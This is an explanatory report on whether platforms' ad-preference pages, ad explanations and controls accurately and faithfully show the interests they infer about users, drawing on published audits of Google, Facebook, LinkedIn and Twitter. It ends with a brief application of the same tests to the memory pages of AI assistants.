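# What ad-preference pages and recommendation explanations teach about AI assistants that show users what they infer about them

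## What do platforms show people about the interests they infer?

Large internet companies such as Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) infer things about their users from searches, page visits, videos and clicks. They may conclude that someone follows sport, has a toddler or owns a home, and then use that conclusion to choose which advertisements, posts or videos the person sees. Since 2009 the platforms have shown people part of this process through lists of the interests assigned to them, notices that give reasons for a particular ad, and buttons for changing what comes next. AI assistants that keep memories of their users have begun to offer similar pages.

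A *displayed inference* is something the system concluded about a person and shows to that person. The *operative profile* is all the information about the person that affects what the system shows them, whether or not that information is displayed. Most research on displayed inferences measures in some way how much they differ from the operative profile.

### Pages, explanations and controls

A *preference page* lists interests or traits that a platform has assigned to a person, often with a way to remove them. Researchers usually call it an "ad preference manager". In the summer of 2017, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues looked for these pages on the websites of dozens of leading advertising firms (*Quantity vs. Quality*, 2019). They found only four that worked, at Google, Facebook and two data brokers, Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. Google's topics were mostly broad, such as "Movies"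 or "Travel", while Facebook's included some as specific as "Steak sauce" and "Mid-City New Orleans". People could remove entries on every page except BlueKai's, which only let them view their interests and opt out.

An *ad explanation* is a notice attached to an ad that explains why the person is seeing it. Facebook users open it from a menu in the corner of the ad. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of Facebook's controls and explanations, describes the explanation's two parts. "Advertiser Choices" covers the advertiser's criteria, such as a location, an interest or a "custom audience" (people the advertiser already has a record of). "Your activity", which Meta added in 2023, covers things the person did that influenced the ad's delivery. Some platforms attach similar notices to recommended posts and videos.

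*Controls* let people change what happens next by removing an interest, asking for less of something, blocking an ad or opting out. Asking Google for fewer ads on a topic does not block the topic. Someone who asks for fewer jewellery ads may still see ads for earrings after searching for them, according to Google's help page *Customize your ads experience*. When someone blocks a single ad, Google tries to keep it away for at least six months, according to *Control your ad experience*. Turning off a whole category goes further, since Google then deletes its information for that category and stops using it for ads. But Google's *Frequently asked questions* also explain that topic choices affect only Google's own services, such as Search and YouTube. People manage their topics for the Google Display Network, the outside sites and apps where Google places ads, on a separate page called Ads Settings,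 according to Google's *About privacy and personalized ads (formerly known as interest-based ads)*.

Most of these displays do not appear alongside the ad or post they describe. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 notices, labels and controls from the mobile apps of six social platforms and counted the actions needed to reach each one. Labels on the ad or post itself took none. Panels behind a menu took a median of two, settings pages four and documentation pages five. Only 9% of the displays about recommendations were visible where a person sees the recommended item, compared with 36% of those about advertising, and 55% of all displays offered no action to take. The counts are a snapshot, and apps differ by region, device and account.

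### From a visit to an ad

Suppose Dana, who has no pets, visits a pet shop's website to buy a dog bed as a gift for a friend who has just adopted a dog.

The shop's site carries code from an advertising network, and that code logs the visit under an identifier. Google tells publishers that its identifier is a cookie (a small file in the browser) or the person's Google Account. The log doesn't show why the person visited. If Dana's flatmate uses the same browser, the flatmate's visits may go into the same record.

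The network then maps the site to a category. Google documented this step in unusual detail for Topics, a Chrome browser tool that did the mapping on the person's own device. Google's *Topics API for Web* gives the example of a visit to dogs.example, which the tool mapped to "/Pets & Animals/Pets/Dogs". The tool used only the site's hostname, not the page or its text. People had assigned topics by hand to 50,000 top sites, and a trained classifier handled the others. In Dana's case, such a mapping gets the person wrong even though it categorizes the site correctly. Other categories rest on even less direct evidence. For example, Google may classify someone as female if most visitors to the sites they use are women.

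The system then determines whether the visit counts for enough to keep. Google's *Driving monetization with ads that reach the right audience* (2009) told publishers that people who visited "a number of sports pages" would join the category "sports enthusiast". Under a rule like that, shopping for one gift might not add a category. Topics used ranking instead. Once a week, the browser picked the person's top five topics, putting those from subject areas that the advertising industry found more useful first and sorting by frequency only within each group. A single visit under a commercially useful heading could therefore outrank daily visits under a less useful one. The tool also drew a topic at random 5% of the time to protect privacy, so some of the error was deliberate. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced changes to the family of tools that included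 Topics, and Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* set out a plan to remove Topics from Chrome by version 150.

Suppose "Pets" is kept after scoring and Dana opens the preference page. The company has to choose what to display and may leave some interests out. Bashir and colleagues warn that preference pages may hide sensitive interests, so counting the listed ones gives only a lower bound. The system may also use information that has no ready name. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), who worked on ad explanations at Meta, report in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* that the inputs to ad models are extremely complex, that the models connect activity to ads in unintuitive ways, and that an explanation has to appear within one or two seconds.

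Finally, the system chooses ads. A dog-food brand may have asked for people interested in pets, and Dana now matches. The pet shop can also reach Dana without an interest category, because Dana recently visited its site. Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) gave the example of a sports shop whose visitors later see its running-shoe discounts on other sites. Deleting "Pets" may not stop these reminder ads. *Greater control with new features in your Ads Settings* (Krafcik, 2018) later announced a separate control for them. An ad can also be chosen to match the article Dana is reading, or through AI-mediated targeting, in which a learned model picks the audience with few or no criteria from the advertiser. A correction may therefore have no visible effect if the same ad can reach the person another way.

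### Four tests of a display

*Accuracy* is the share of displayed inferences that are true of the person, and researchers usually ask the person to judge. If Dana's page lists "Pets", "Travel" and "Movies" and Dana cares only about travel and movies, two of the three are accurate. The person's own rating is an imperfect measure. Dana may reject "Pets" in March and adopt a cat in May, and a company selling dog beds may care only whether people buy them, even if those people say they aren't interested in pets.

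*Completeness* is how much of the operative profile, or of the reasons for one output, the display includes. Dana's page would be incomplete if the system also used a guess about household income, or the record of the shop visit itself, without showing it. Outsiders can test completeness only partly, because they cannot see the operative profile. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) note that an ad network might infer one interest, serve ads about a second interest that correlates with it, and list only the first. They therefore tested for an extreme failure they call opacity, in which some browsing significantly changes the ads but not the settings page.

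An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that caused the output. Suppose Dana sees a dog-food ad, and the explanation lists an interest in pets as the reason. But the brand had uploaded a list of email addresses that included Dana's and asked the platform to show the ad to everyone on it. "Pets" is in Dana's profile, but Dana would have seen the ad without it, so the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete, if it gives one real cause and leaves out another.

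An *effective correction* changes what the system later does, not only what the page shows. If Dana deletes "Pets", the correction is effective if she then gets fewer dog-food ads, but not if the only change is to the list. Datta and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of this. "Effectful choice" requires only that changing a setting changes the ads in some way, even if adding an interest in cars leads to fewer car ads. "Ad choice" requires that removing an interest reduce the ads related to it, which is closer to what most people would expect from a delete button. The screen itself is little help in predicting the result. Guo and Wei found that 86% of the displays that offered an action did not state its scope or duration.

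A page can easily have one of these properties without another. If Dana's page listed only "Travel" and "Movies" while the shop visit caused the ads, it would be accurate but badly incomplete. If it listed "Pets", and that category was the only reason for the dog-food ads, the entry would be false about Dana but faithful to how the system chose the ads. The second page is more useful to Dana, who can see the mistake and delete it.

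Datta and colleagues found that Google's settings page did not show everything that affected people's ads. They sent one group of simulated users to websites about substance abuse while a control group waited. Only the first group then received ads for a rehabilitation centre, yet the two groups' settings pages did not differ. Removing an interest from the page could still be effective. In another experiment, two groups visited a dating site and one then removed the dating interest from its settings. Dating ads stayed among the top ads only for the group that kept the interest. Google has since changed its settings pages considerably, so these results are historical, but the same method can still be used. Such an experiment can prove that a page omits something, but not that the page is complete. It can also prove that a correction worked, although finding no effect may only mean that the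 experiment was too small.

### From 2009 to the memory pages of AI assistants

Google opened its preference page, then named Ads Preferences Manager, on 11 March 2009. Its launch post confirms that date, and ClickZ's *Few Google Users Are Opting Out of Behavioral Targeting*, a trade report from December 2009, treats the page as nine months old. Yahoo had opened its own preference page the week before that report. Some later accounts date Google's page to 2011. Bashir and colleagues, for example, rely on an October 2011 news article about the extension of ad preferences to search and Gmail. Yoon (2011), a Google product manager, announced a preferences manager for those two services together with a "Why these ads?" link, an early form of ad explanation.

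In June 2014, Facebook announced a tool that people could open from any ad to learn why they were seeing it and to add or remove interests (Facebook, 2014). In the company's example, Facebook infers that someone who researches televisions is interested in electronics. The same announcement told American users that Facebook would begin to use their activity on outside websites and apps for advertising. Google had also launched its ad-preferences page on the day it started interest-based ads. Both companies introduced these displays alongside a new use of people's data, to help reassure them. Thulasi (2019) acknowledged that Facebook's early explanations had highlighted only one or two reasons, and promised to give more.

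In October 2022 Google began to roll out My Ad Center. Dischler (2022), in *Your ads, your choice*, presented it as a single place to choose topics and brands, limit sensitive subjects and decide which activity Google may use for ads. My Ad Center also covered Google's guesses about users' traits. AdExchanger's *Google Intros Privacy Controls For YouTube, Search And Discover* lists age range, household income and relationship status among these traits, and reports that Google had not previously given users control over what it inferred from their activity.

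Meta revised its ad explanations in February 2023 and extended the new version to parts of Instagram between October 2023 and April 2025. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) describes summaries, grouped by topic, of how a person's activity "may inform the machine learning models" that shape and deliver ads. This is more cautious than stating what caused a particular ad. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This*, machine learning models similar to those that deliver ads also produce the list of activity shown in the explanation.

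In 2024 OpenAI added memory to its assistant ChatGPT, with a page where users could read and delete what it had stored. Some assistants now also offer a *memory summary*, a written description of what the assistant remembers about its user. The same four tests apply because these assistants also draw conclusions from behaviour, display some of them and act on a profile that may not match the display. If Dana asks an assistant which dog bed to buy, it may store that Dana has a dog. It may or may not list this on the page, and if Dana deletes the entry, it may still suggest dog-friendly hotels.

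## How accurate were the interests on display?

In three audits published between 2019 and 2024, people judged the interests on their own preference pages. Between about 29% and 73% of the entries failed, and much of that range comes from differences in what counted as a failure. Google's guesses about gender and age were far more accurate than its lists of interests.

### People rate their own lists

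In 2018, Bashir and colleagues paid 82 students in Pakistan and 138 people in the United States to install a browser extension that copied their interests from the four preference pages the researchers had found. The extension then drew 20 interests at random from each person's Google, Facebook and eXelate lists and asked the person to rate their interest in each on a five-point scale. Participants did not rate their BlueKai interests because BlueKai displayed them as images, which the extension could not immediately turn into questions.

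Participants gave one of the top two ratings to only 27% of the entries. No platform did better than the others, although Facebook's lists averaged 524 interests per person, Google's 42 and eXelate's nine. Some of the American participants said they had already edited their lists, but they rated them no higher.

The platforms also listed different interests for the same person. To compare lists that used different words, the researchers sorted every interest into one of 465 common categories, so that "Real Estate" on one list could match "Property" on another. They then calculated what share of a person's categories on one platform also appeared on another. For most pairs of platforms, the median was 25% or less. Facebook's list was an exception, typically covering 59–76% of the categories on the others. A list with hundreds of entries, like Facebook's, will match many entries on other lists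 by chance, so this is weak evidence that Facebook knew people better. Low overlap need not mean error, because a search company and a data broker may each see a different part of someone's life. But a person who checked only Google's page would have learned little about what other companies had concluded.

Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022) investigated why Facebook assigns users the wrong interests. According to NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, they created 14 new accounts, controlled everything each account did and tracked which interests Facebook added. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to add an interest. Facebook also appeared to ignore context. For example, Sabir says someone who posts about disliking green cheese may then get ads for it. The researchers judged 33.2% of the accounts' interests inaccurate or irrelevant. Because the accounts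 had no tastes of their own, the researchers could only judge whether the interests made sense given what each account had done.

The team then asked 146 people from different parts of the world about their own Facebook interests, and they said that 29.3% did not interest them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 73% of entries that fell short of strong interest in Bashir and colleagues' audit, because a topic of mild interest would be included in the 73% but may well be left out of the 29.3%.

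### 45,310 ratings on four platforms

The largest of the three audits reports the whole range of ratings, which makes the gap easier to understand. For *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (2024), Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues recruited 154 people from 25 countries through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. About three-quarters were 35 or younger, and 65% were men. A browser extension collected each person's interests from Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter (now X), mixed them together and hid which platform each came from. Participants were then asked to rate the relevance of at least 200 of their interests, or all of them if there were fewer, from one star to five. The researchers added nonsense strings to catch people who rated without reading. The median participant rated 276 interests, and the whole group rated 45,310.

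The researchers also built a deliberately simple method of inferring interests to compare with the platforms' methods. It took the websites a person had visited in the past two months, looked up the topics that Chrome's Topics classifier assigned to each domain name, and kept the 25 most frequent topics. The table shows how participants rated the results.

| Source of the interests | Median entries per person | 1 star | 1 or 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 or 5 stars |
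|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing-history method | 25 (fixed) | 19.4% | 34.2% | 19.1% | 46.7% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 21.1% | 37.9% | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| Google | 43 | 23.6% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| Facebook | 317 | 29.5% | 44.4% | 17.0% | 38.6% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.1% | 48.4% | 14.9% | 36.7% |

Caravaca and colleagues call an interest relevant if it got four or five stars and irrelevant if it got one or two. By that standard, fewer than half of the interests on each platform were relevant. As the one-star column shows, participants gave one star to 29.5% of Facebook's entries, almost exactly the share that Sabir and colleagues' participants said was not of interest. If Sabir's participants rejected only the topics they cared nothing about, the two audits' results are consistent. Bashir and colleagues' 27% is still lower than any figure in the last column, which could be due to the wording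 of the question, the sample or the year.

The browsing-history method, which used only domain names and a public classifier, produced the highest share of relevant interests. But LinkedIn did better when the researchers averaged each person's ratings, with 22.6% of participants giving it a mean of four stars or more, against 17.8% for the browsing method. The browsing method also had an easier task because it produced only 25 broad topics, and a topic like "Shopping" is easier to get right than one like "Steak sauce". In the same audit, interests with larger audiences tended to get higher ratings, most clearly on Facebook and Twitter. A fairer comparison would set the method's 25 topics against each platform's own best 25, but the platforms don't reveal which those are. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that more data and more complex inference must produce better entries.

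Larger profiles had higher error rates. Participants who rated more interests found a larger share of them irrelevant. The extension's ordering may explain some of this. It showed people the interests from their recent ads first, and those tended to get better ratings, so anyone who stopped early had rated a slightly favourable selection. The effect is probably small, because the extension captured only about a dozen interest-based ads per person who received any, compared with a median of 276 ratings.

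Facebook's median list had 317 entries, and participants rated 44.4% of Facebook's entries irrelevant, which suggests about 141 irrelevant entries on one list. The same calculation for Google gives 17. These numbers are only illustrative. The 317 is a median, while the 44.4% pools everyone's ratings, so people who rated many entries count for more. Applying one error rate to every list also ignores the rise in errors with list size. Most participants rated only part of their lists, and some of the 141 would be two-star topics that the person finds marginal rather than wrong. Still, cleaning up a Facebook list by hand would take far more work than cleaning up a Google one because Facebook's lists are longer, even though the two error rates are close.

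### The interests behind the ads

Inaccurate interests matter less if the platform seldom uses them to target ads. To find out how often it does, Caravaca and colleagues read the explanations attached to 1,477 ads shown to participants because of an interest, and looked up how the participants had rated those interests. They had to exclude Google because its explanations did not name the interest.

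The interests behind the ads were rated more relevant than the lists as a whole. On Facebook, 61.5% were rated relevant, compared with 38.6% of the full list, and 22.9% were rated irrelevant, compared with 44.4%. On Twitter, 62.1% were rated relevant, compared with 45.7% of the full list. The difference was smaller on LinkedIn, at 49.7% compared with 42.0%.

The audit gives Twitter's starting figure for relevant interests as 45.7%, but elsewhere as 36.7%. Twitter's list mixed 374 ordinary interests with keywords, which could be any term from a tweet the person had interacted with. Its ad explanations never mentioned keywords, so the researchers probably left them out of the 45.7%. They say they did this in a related comparison of audience sizes, but they don't say so here. They did not adjust the starting figure for irrelevant interests, which is still the 48.4% for the full list. The rise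 in relevant interests is therefore probably a fair comparison, but the reported fall in irrelevant ones, from 48.4% to 18.7%, is probably too large.

Caravaca and colleagues infer that the platforms can tell which interests are more relevant and withhold this ranking from users and advertisers. If they are right, a preference page lists interests as equals even though the system weighs them very differently, and the profile used to choose ads is more accurate than the one displayed. Someone who saw dozens of silly entries would then underestimate how well the system could choose ads for them.

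A more ordinary explanation, which the researchers also recognise, is that advertisers choose which interests to target and tend to choose popular ones. On Facebook, the median interest on participants' lists had an audience of 50 million, compared with 180 million for the median interest used in an ad. Popular interests get better ratings anyway, so the interests used in ads would be rated better than the list even if Facebook had no ranking. LinkedIn's results partly support this explanation. Nearly all its interests have large audiences, which leaves advertisers little room to favour popular ones, and its share of relevant interests rose the least. But its share of irrelevant interests still fell from 37.9% to 22.5%, so popularity may not explain the whole difference. Comparing equally popular interests, some used in ads and some not, would help separate the two causes. The published analysis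 does not do this, so an undisclosed ranking remains plausible but unproven.

### Age, gender and household

Guesses about a person's traits are easier to check than guesses about their interests, because most are clearly right or wrong. Caravaca and colleagues asked participants to mark each of Google's guesses about their traits as correct or incorrect. Google was right about gender in 94.4% of cases and about age in 84.4%. It did worse on whether people had children (73.2%), whether they owned their home (66.4%) and their relationship status (61.5%). Home ownership had only two possible values, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Google displayed household income for only 11 people, too few to judge its accuracy.

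The most accurate traits may be the ones Google least needed to infer. People can enter their gender and date of birth when they open an account. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) reports that Google described age, gender and language as self-reported. Google assigned home ownership by comparing a person's activity with that of people who had told Google they were in the category. The 94.4% may therefore measure how often people fill in a form truthfully more than how well Google infers traits from behaviour.

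Earlier results for gender look much worse, mostly because of how the researchers counted. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked 501 people on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk to paste in the contents of their Ad Settings page, then compared Google's guesses with the age and gender each person reported. They date the survey to October 2014, although their introduction mentions 2016. At the time, Google showed one guess based on its own services and another based on its advertising network. For people signed in to Google, the services guess about gender was right for 66%, wrong for only 5%, and missing for the other 29%.

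If people without a guess are left out, Google was right about 93% of the time (66 of every 71 guesses). The same calculation gives about 90% for the advertising network's guess about gender, and 88% and 80% for the two guesses about age. People who were not signed in rarely got a guess, and when they did, the network's guesses about age were right half the time.

*Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found that Google was right about gender for 95% of participants and about age for 89%. The paper describes these rates as much higher than earlier research had reported. Most of the apparent improvement in gender disappears when both studies count only the guesses Google made. The larger change was that Google guessed more often, and by late 2022 it had assigned a gender to 97% of participants. Google was less accurate for some groups. It misclassified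 all four non-binary participants and got the age range right for only 72% of people aged 18 to 24.

### A list that keeps changing

Reitinger and colleagues designed their study to track Google's page over time, which one-off audits cannot do. For a week in late 2022, a browser extension copied Google's page after every fifth web page that 158 Americans each visited, producing 46,457 copies. Google has since renamed the page and moved it into My Ad Center.

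Only two participants kept the same number of attributes all week, and for the median participant the number changed 28 times. The researchers count traits, companies and places as attributes, as well as interests, but interests made up 87% of the new ones. Most new interests refined something already on the list, as when Google added genetics for someone who already had neuroscience. Among participants whose lists weren't empty at the start, the median participant had gained new attributes equal to about a third of the original number by the end of the week, without counting removals.

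Some of these changes seemed to follow browsing closely. In 46% of cases where new interests appeared, at least one belonged to the same broad category as a page the person had visited in the previous ten minutes or so. But broad categories such as "Arts & Entertainment" match easily, and the researchers could not see what people did on other devices. They treat the link as a correlation. The rapid turnover is better established, and it means an audit like Caravaca and colleagues' describes a list that may have changed by the next day. The study did not ask participants to rate their interests, so the word "Accurate" in its subtitle applies only to age and gender.

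The researchers also looked for signs that Google filtered the page. They ran their own classifier on the web pages people visited and compared its results with Google's. On average, 9% of the interests the classifier assigned to a person were sensitive, covering subjects such as health, religion or dating, compared with 3% of those on Google's page. Lack of access probably doesn't explain the gap, because Google's trackers were present on sites in all 58 sensitive categories the classifier found. Google may decline to make such inferences, or it may make them and leave them off the page, and the study can't show which. The 9% is also a rough figure, because the classifier was right only about 71% of the time. Still, the lower share on Google's page is consistent with the omission that Datta and colleagues found in their substance-abuse experiment. An accuracy score based on the page doesn't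 cover any inferences Google left off it.

### "Not interested" and "not true"

Suppose an auditor asks Dana, who once shopped for a dog bed for a friend, to rate the interest "Pets", and Dana gives it one star. The entry is wrong if it means that Dana cares about pets, but right if it means only that Dana has looked at pet products. Preference pages rarely make clear which meaning applies. Unlike a label such as "Homeowner", an interest depends partly on how people see themselves.

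A company that cares only whether people buy could therefore dismiss self-ratings. Bashir and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they asked participants whether they remembered seeing ads on each topic and, if so, whether the ads had been relevant and useful. People mostly didn't find ads useful on topics they had rated low. This weakens the company's argument but doesn't refute it, because people forget ads, and an ad may lead to a purchase without seeming useful.

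The results depend heavily on the cut-off for counting an interest as relevant. In Bashir and colleagues' audit, 86–91% of participants found fewer than half of their interests relevant when only the top two ratings counted. When the middle rating also counted, the figure fell to 52–56%. The cut-off matters just as much in Caravaca and colleagues' ratings for Facebook, where 38.6% of the list was relevant if an entry needed four stars, 55.6% if it needed three and 70.5% if it needed two. From the same data, one could truthfully report that most of Facebook's interests were irrelevant or that most were at least somewhat relevant. The order of the five sources in the table is the same at every cut-off, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

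People may also misreport their own interests. Caravaca and colleagues checked for this using 188 interests that appeared both on a platform's list and in the person's browsing-history topics. Participants rated these much higher than the platforms' other entries, so their answers bore some relation to what they did online. The check gives less support to the low ratings, since people might give one star to a topic that embarrasses them or whose name they don't recognise.

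*Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) used ads instead of self-ratings. It counted an interest as relevant if its meaning was similar enough to the category of at least one ad the person had received. This measure also depends on where the cut-off is set, and the paper used three similarity thresholds. The method is partly circular, because if Facebook wrongly listed "Pets" for Dana and sent dog-food ads as a result, the ads would make the mistake look correct.

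None of these methods can find an interest that the platform missed, because they all start from the displayed list. For *How to measure musical preference on Facebook*, Kmetty and Németh (2020) instead asked 150 Hungarians in 2019 how much they liked various kinds of music, then compared the answers with the advertising interests in the participants' Facebook data. Facebook had tagged 81% of them with rock, and it overstated the popularity of rock, electronic music and hip-hop compared with the survey. Kmetty and Németh suggest a commercial reason, which is that a platform will add an interest on little evidence if it would rather reach some people who dislike rock than miss any who like it.

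The survey also found gaps in the interests Facebook listed. World music was the second most popular genre in the answers, but Facebook had tagged only 30% of participants with it. People may disagree about what the term covers, however. Facebook also had no category for *mulatós*, a popular Hungarian style that mixes Roma wedding music with techno. Asking fans of the style to rate every entry on their Facebook page would not have revealed that their favourite music was missing.

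## Did ad explanations give the real reasons?

People can judge whether they like rock music, but not whether an interest in rock is the reason they are seeing a particular ad, because only the platform and the advertiser know whom the advertiser asked to reach. Researchers have therefore checked explanations by buying ads themselves. They choose the targeting criteria, deliver the ad to volunteers, and compare the explanation each volunteer sees with those criteria.

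### Buying ads to find out

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) did this on Facebook for *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through co-workers and family, and gave them a browser extension that copied each Facebook ad they saw and its explanation. It was hard to get a test ad in front of so few people, so the researchers targeted attributes from the volunteers' own preference pages and usually bid €25 per thousand views, instead of the €7–8 Facebook suggested. They also narrowed the audience to the volunteers' city, or to an uploaded list of public voter records or phone numbers that included the volunteers. The ads recommended holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, each worded slightly differently so the researchers could tell the campaigns apart.

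Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, yielding 254 explanations from 14 people. That sample is too small to estimate how often explanations fail across Facebook, but one clear failure is enough to show that they can. The researchers could also vary the criteria between campaigns and look for a rule behind what Facebook displayed.

The method tests only the advertiser's part in the decision. Facebook also runs an auction and predicts who will respond to each ad, and the study left those steps out. An explanation could therefore match the advertiser's criteria exactly and still omit Facebook's reasons for showing someone the ad.

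In a talk on the study, Andreou and colleagues illustrated their definitions with an ad targeted at people interested in both koalas and kangaroos, shown to someone who also likes wallabies. An explanation is *incomplete* if it leaves out koalas or kangaroos. It is *incorrect* if it says the advertiser wanted people interested in wallabies, and *misleading* if it says the advertiser may have wanted them.

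Most of Facebook's explanations had two parts. One part stated an attribute as fact, beginning "One reason you're seeing this ad". The other began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad", so the age range, gender and location it listed were only possibilities.

### One attribute out of several

The researchers targeted people with two particular attributes in 51 campaigns and three in 28. Facebook never gave more than one of these attributes as a reason, although every volunteer who saw the ads had all of them.

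Facebook seemed to choose that one attribute by a fixed rule. Demographic attributes took priority, followed by interests, then the advertiser's own list of contacts, and finally behaviours, such as using Gmail. If two attributes were of the same type, Facebook showed the one that more of its users had, such as "Video games" (915 million people) instead of "Photography" (659 million). The order in which the researchers entered the attributes made no difference. All 52 explanations from the 23 campaigns that tested this rule fitted it.

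Some parts of the rule have more support than others. Interests took precedence over a contact list in all 36 campaigns that combined only those two types, but the ranking of lists above behaviours depends on four campaigns. The rule describes how Facebook's explanations worked before the study appeared in February 2018. Facebook has since changed them, as Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) document in *A Year Under the DSA*.

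A member of the team described one of the test ads in an article for The Conversation. The researchers aimed the ad at a list of volunteers' email addresses and added the interests "Photography" and "Facebook". Facebook told the volunteers only that they were seeing the ad because they were interested in Facebook, which was true of 1.3 billion other people. It did not tell them that the advertiser had selected them by email address.

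This also makes it harder to measure how common such targeting is. Relying on Facebook's explanations, the team found that 2% of the more than 50,000 advertisers it observed in 2017 and 2018 used personal details such as email addresses to target people. The true share was probably higher, because Facebook would give an interest instead of a contact list whenever an ad used both.

### How a true reason can mislead

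According to The Conversation's article, when an advertiser typed "alcoholic" into Facebook's targeting tool, the suggestions included people interested in "Alcoholics Anonymous". Suppose an online casino that wants to reach people who have struggled with addiction chooses that interest and adds a second one, "Facebook". In a town with 100,000 Facebook users, 80,000 have the interest "Facebook", 1,000 have "Alcoholics Anonymous", and 800, including Dana, have both.

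Dana opens the explanation and reads that the casino wants to reach people interested in Facebook. That is true, but Dana will probably conclude that the casino is advertising to almost everyone in town and used nothing private. The casino's criteria, which also included "Alcoholics Anonymous", covered only 800 people. Without "Facebook", they would have covered 1,000, and without "Alcoholics Anonymous", 80,000, so the explanation gives the criterion that did the least to single Dana out.

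This explanation is faithful by the first section's tests, because Dana wouldn't have seen the ad without the interest in Facebook, but it is incomplete. It also points Dana to the wrong correction. Deleting "Facebook" might stop this ad, but "Alcoholics Anonymous" would stay in the profile, and the casino could pair it with "Music" next time.

Dana can tell from the phrase "one reason" that other reasons exist, but not that one of them matters far more. When people give a single reason, listeners usually take it to be the main one. "There may be other reasons" does not help much either, because Facebook followed it with harmless possibilities, such as being over 18 and living nearby. Facebook also appears to have used the same wording when an advertiser had chosen only one interest, so Dana can't treat it as a sign that something is missing. Andreou and colleagues did not ask people what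 they concluded from the explanations, so Dana's conclusions are only what a reasonable reader would infer.

An advertiser who knew the rule could use it to hide whom an ad targeted. The Conversation's article suggests that adding "interested in Facebook" could hide the targeting of people with incomes below $20,000. That example is less certain than Dana's, because income was a demographic attribute, often supplied by a data broker, and the published tests of the rule did not pair a broker's attribute with an interest. Dana's case uses two interests, the situation the researchers tested most directly.

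### Reasons Facebook added or left out

In 65 campaigns the researchers did not specify a location, but Facebook still suggested in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in a certain place, which was always where the volunteer was at the time. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook filled in the location automatically, and they do not believe it meant to mislead anyone. They report no case in which Facebook stated as fact an attribute they hadn't used. As far as the study could tell, the reasons Facebook stated as fact were true, and the problems were the reasons it left out and the ones it added as possibilities.

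Facebook's explanations left out the most when an advertiser used data brokers, companies that compile information about people from sources such as public records and shop purchases. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that Facebook offered American advertisers, including people's net worth and whether they paid mainly in cash. If an advertiser used one of these, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute. For example, a volunteer could learn that an ad was "based on data provided by Acxiom", but not whether the data concerned income, debts or housing.

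Facebook's preference page did not list attributes from data brokers, although two test campaigns used them to reach volunteers. A Facebook representative had said the company deliberately left these attributes out because it had not collected the data itself. But they affected which ads people saw, so they were part of the profile Facebook used for targeting.

The researchers also found 205 attributes across 24 volunteers that appeared in ad explanations but never in the daily copies of the volunteers' preference pages. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because 55 of the 205 were profile details such as schools and languages, most of which people could find elsewhere on Facebook, and others may have been on the page for less than a day.

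Facebook's page also gave a reason for each interest it listed, but 97% of these reasons were too vague to act on. For example, Facebook would tell people that they had liked a page related to the interest, but not which page. Someone who wanted to stop Facebook from inferring an interest in a political cause would not know which like to undo. The reasons may still have been true. When the researchers created a new account and liked 22 pages, Facebook added 27 interests and attributed all of them to likes.

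### Sensitive traits missing from Google's page

Google's preference page also had gaps, some of them concerning health. In the early 2010s Google promised not to link a person's cookie to interest categories based on health, religion or sexual orientation, or to use such categories for interest-based ads. For the Worcester Polytechnic Institute thesis *Validating the Veracity of User Data Collected and Disclosed by Ad Networks*, Tatar (2012) tested several companies' preference pages. Each test involved visiting the same 15 websites every day for ten days, recording the ads and checking the preference page after each visit.

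In the Google test, Tatar searched for "skin cancer" on a medical website, which passed the search words to DoubleClick, Google's advertising company. Ads about cancer then appeared on unrelated sites, including CBS News's technology page. Google's preference page never listed an interest in health. In the Yahoo test, similar searches led to no such ads, but Yahoo's page listed "General Health".

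Tatar had no control group, so the cancer ads might have appeared anyway. Datta and colleagues similarly criticize a paper Tatar wrote with Tatar's thesis adviser, Craig Wills. They note that its tests were mostly manual and small, with no statistical analysis, although it reached much the same conclusion as their own work.

Their substance-abuse experiment, described earlier, did have a control group. Google showed the rehabilitation centre's ads more than 3,300 times to the 500 simulated users who had visited the websites. The result held in three more versions of the experiment in July 2014. Visiting websites about disability also led to ads for mobility equipment, but tests with sites about infertility, mental disorders and adult content found no significant effect.

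These results do not prove that Google had secretly labelled anyone as interested in substance abuse. The simulated users had visited the rehabilitation centre's own website, so its ads may have been targeted at people who had visited that site. Google could then have kept its promise about sensitive categories while still using a sensitive visit to choose ads. Either way, the settings page would be incomplete, because it did not show information that changed the ads. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

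### What one explanation cannot show

Even a complete and faithful explanation covers only one ad shown to one person. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations are therefore a poor way to detect some of the most serious harms. For example, a platform might infer that someone drinks or gambles heavily and send that person more and more ads for alcohol or betting. Each ad's explanation could be accurate without revealing the harm, which would come from the whole series. People also can't use their own explanations to find out who wasn't shown an ad.

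In an experiment that illustrates the second problem, Datta and colleagues set the gender of simulated users on Google's settings page and had all of them visit job websites. Google then showed the male group 1,852 ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000, and showed the female group 318. A man who saw one of these ads could have learned from an honest explanation that his gender played a part, but not how rarely women saw it. When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, the ads had almost disappeared and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

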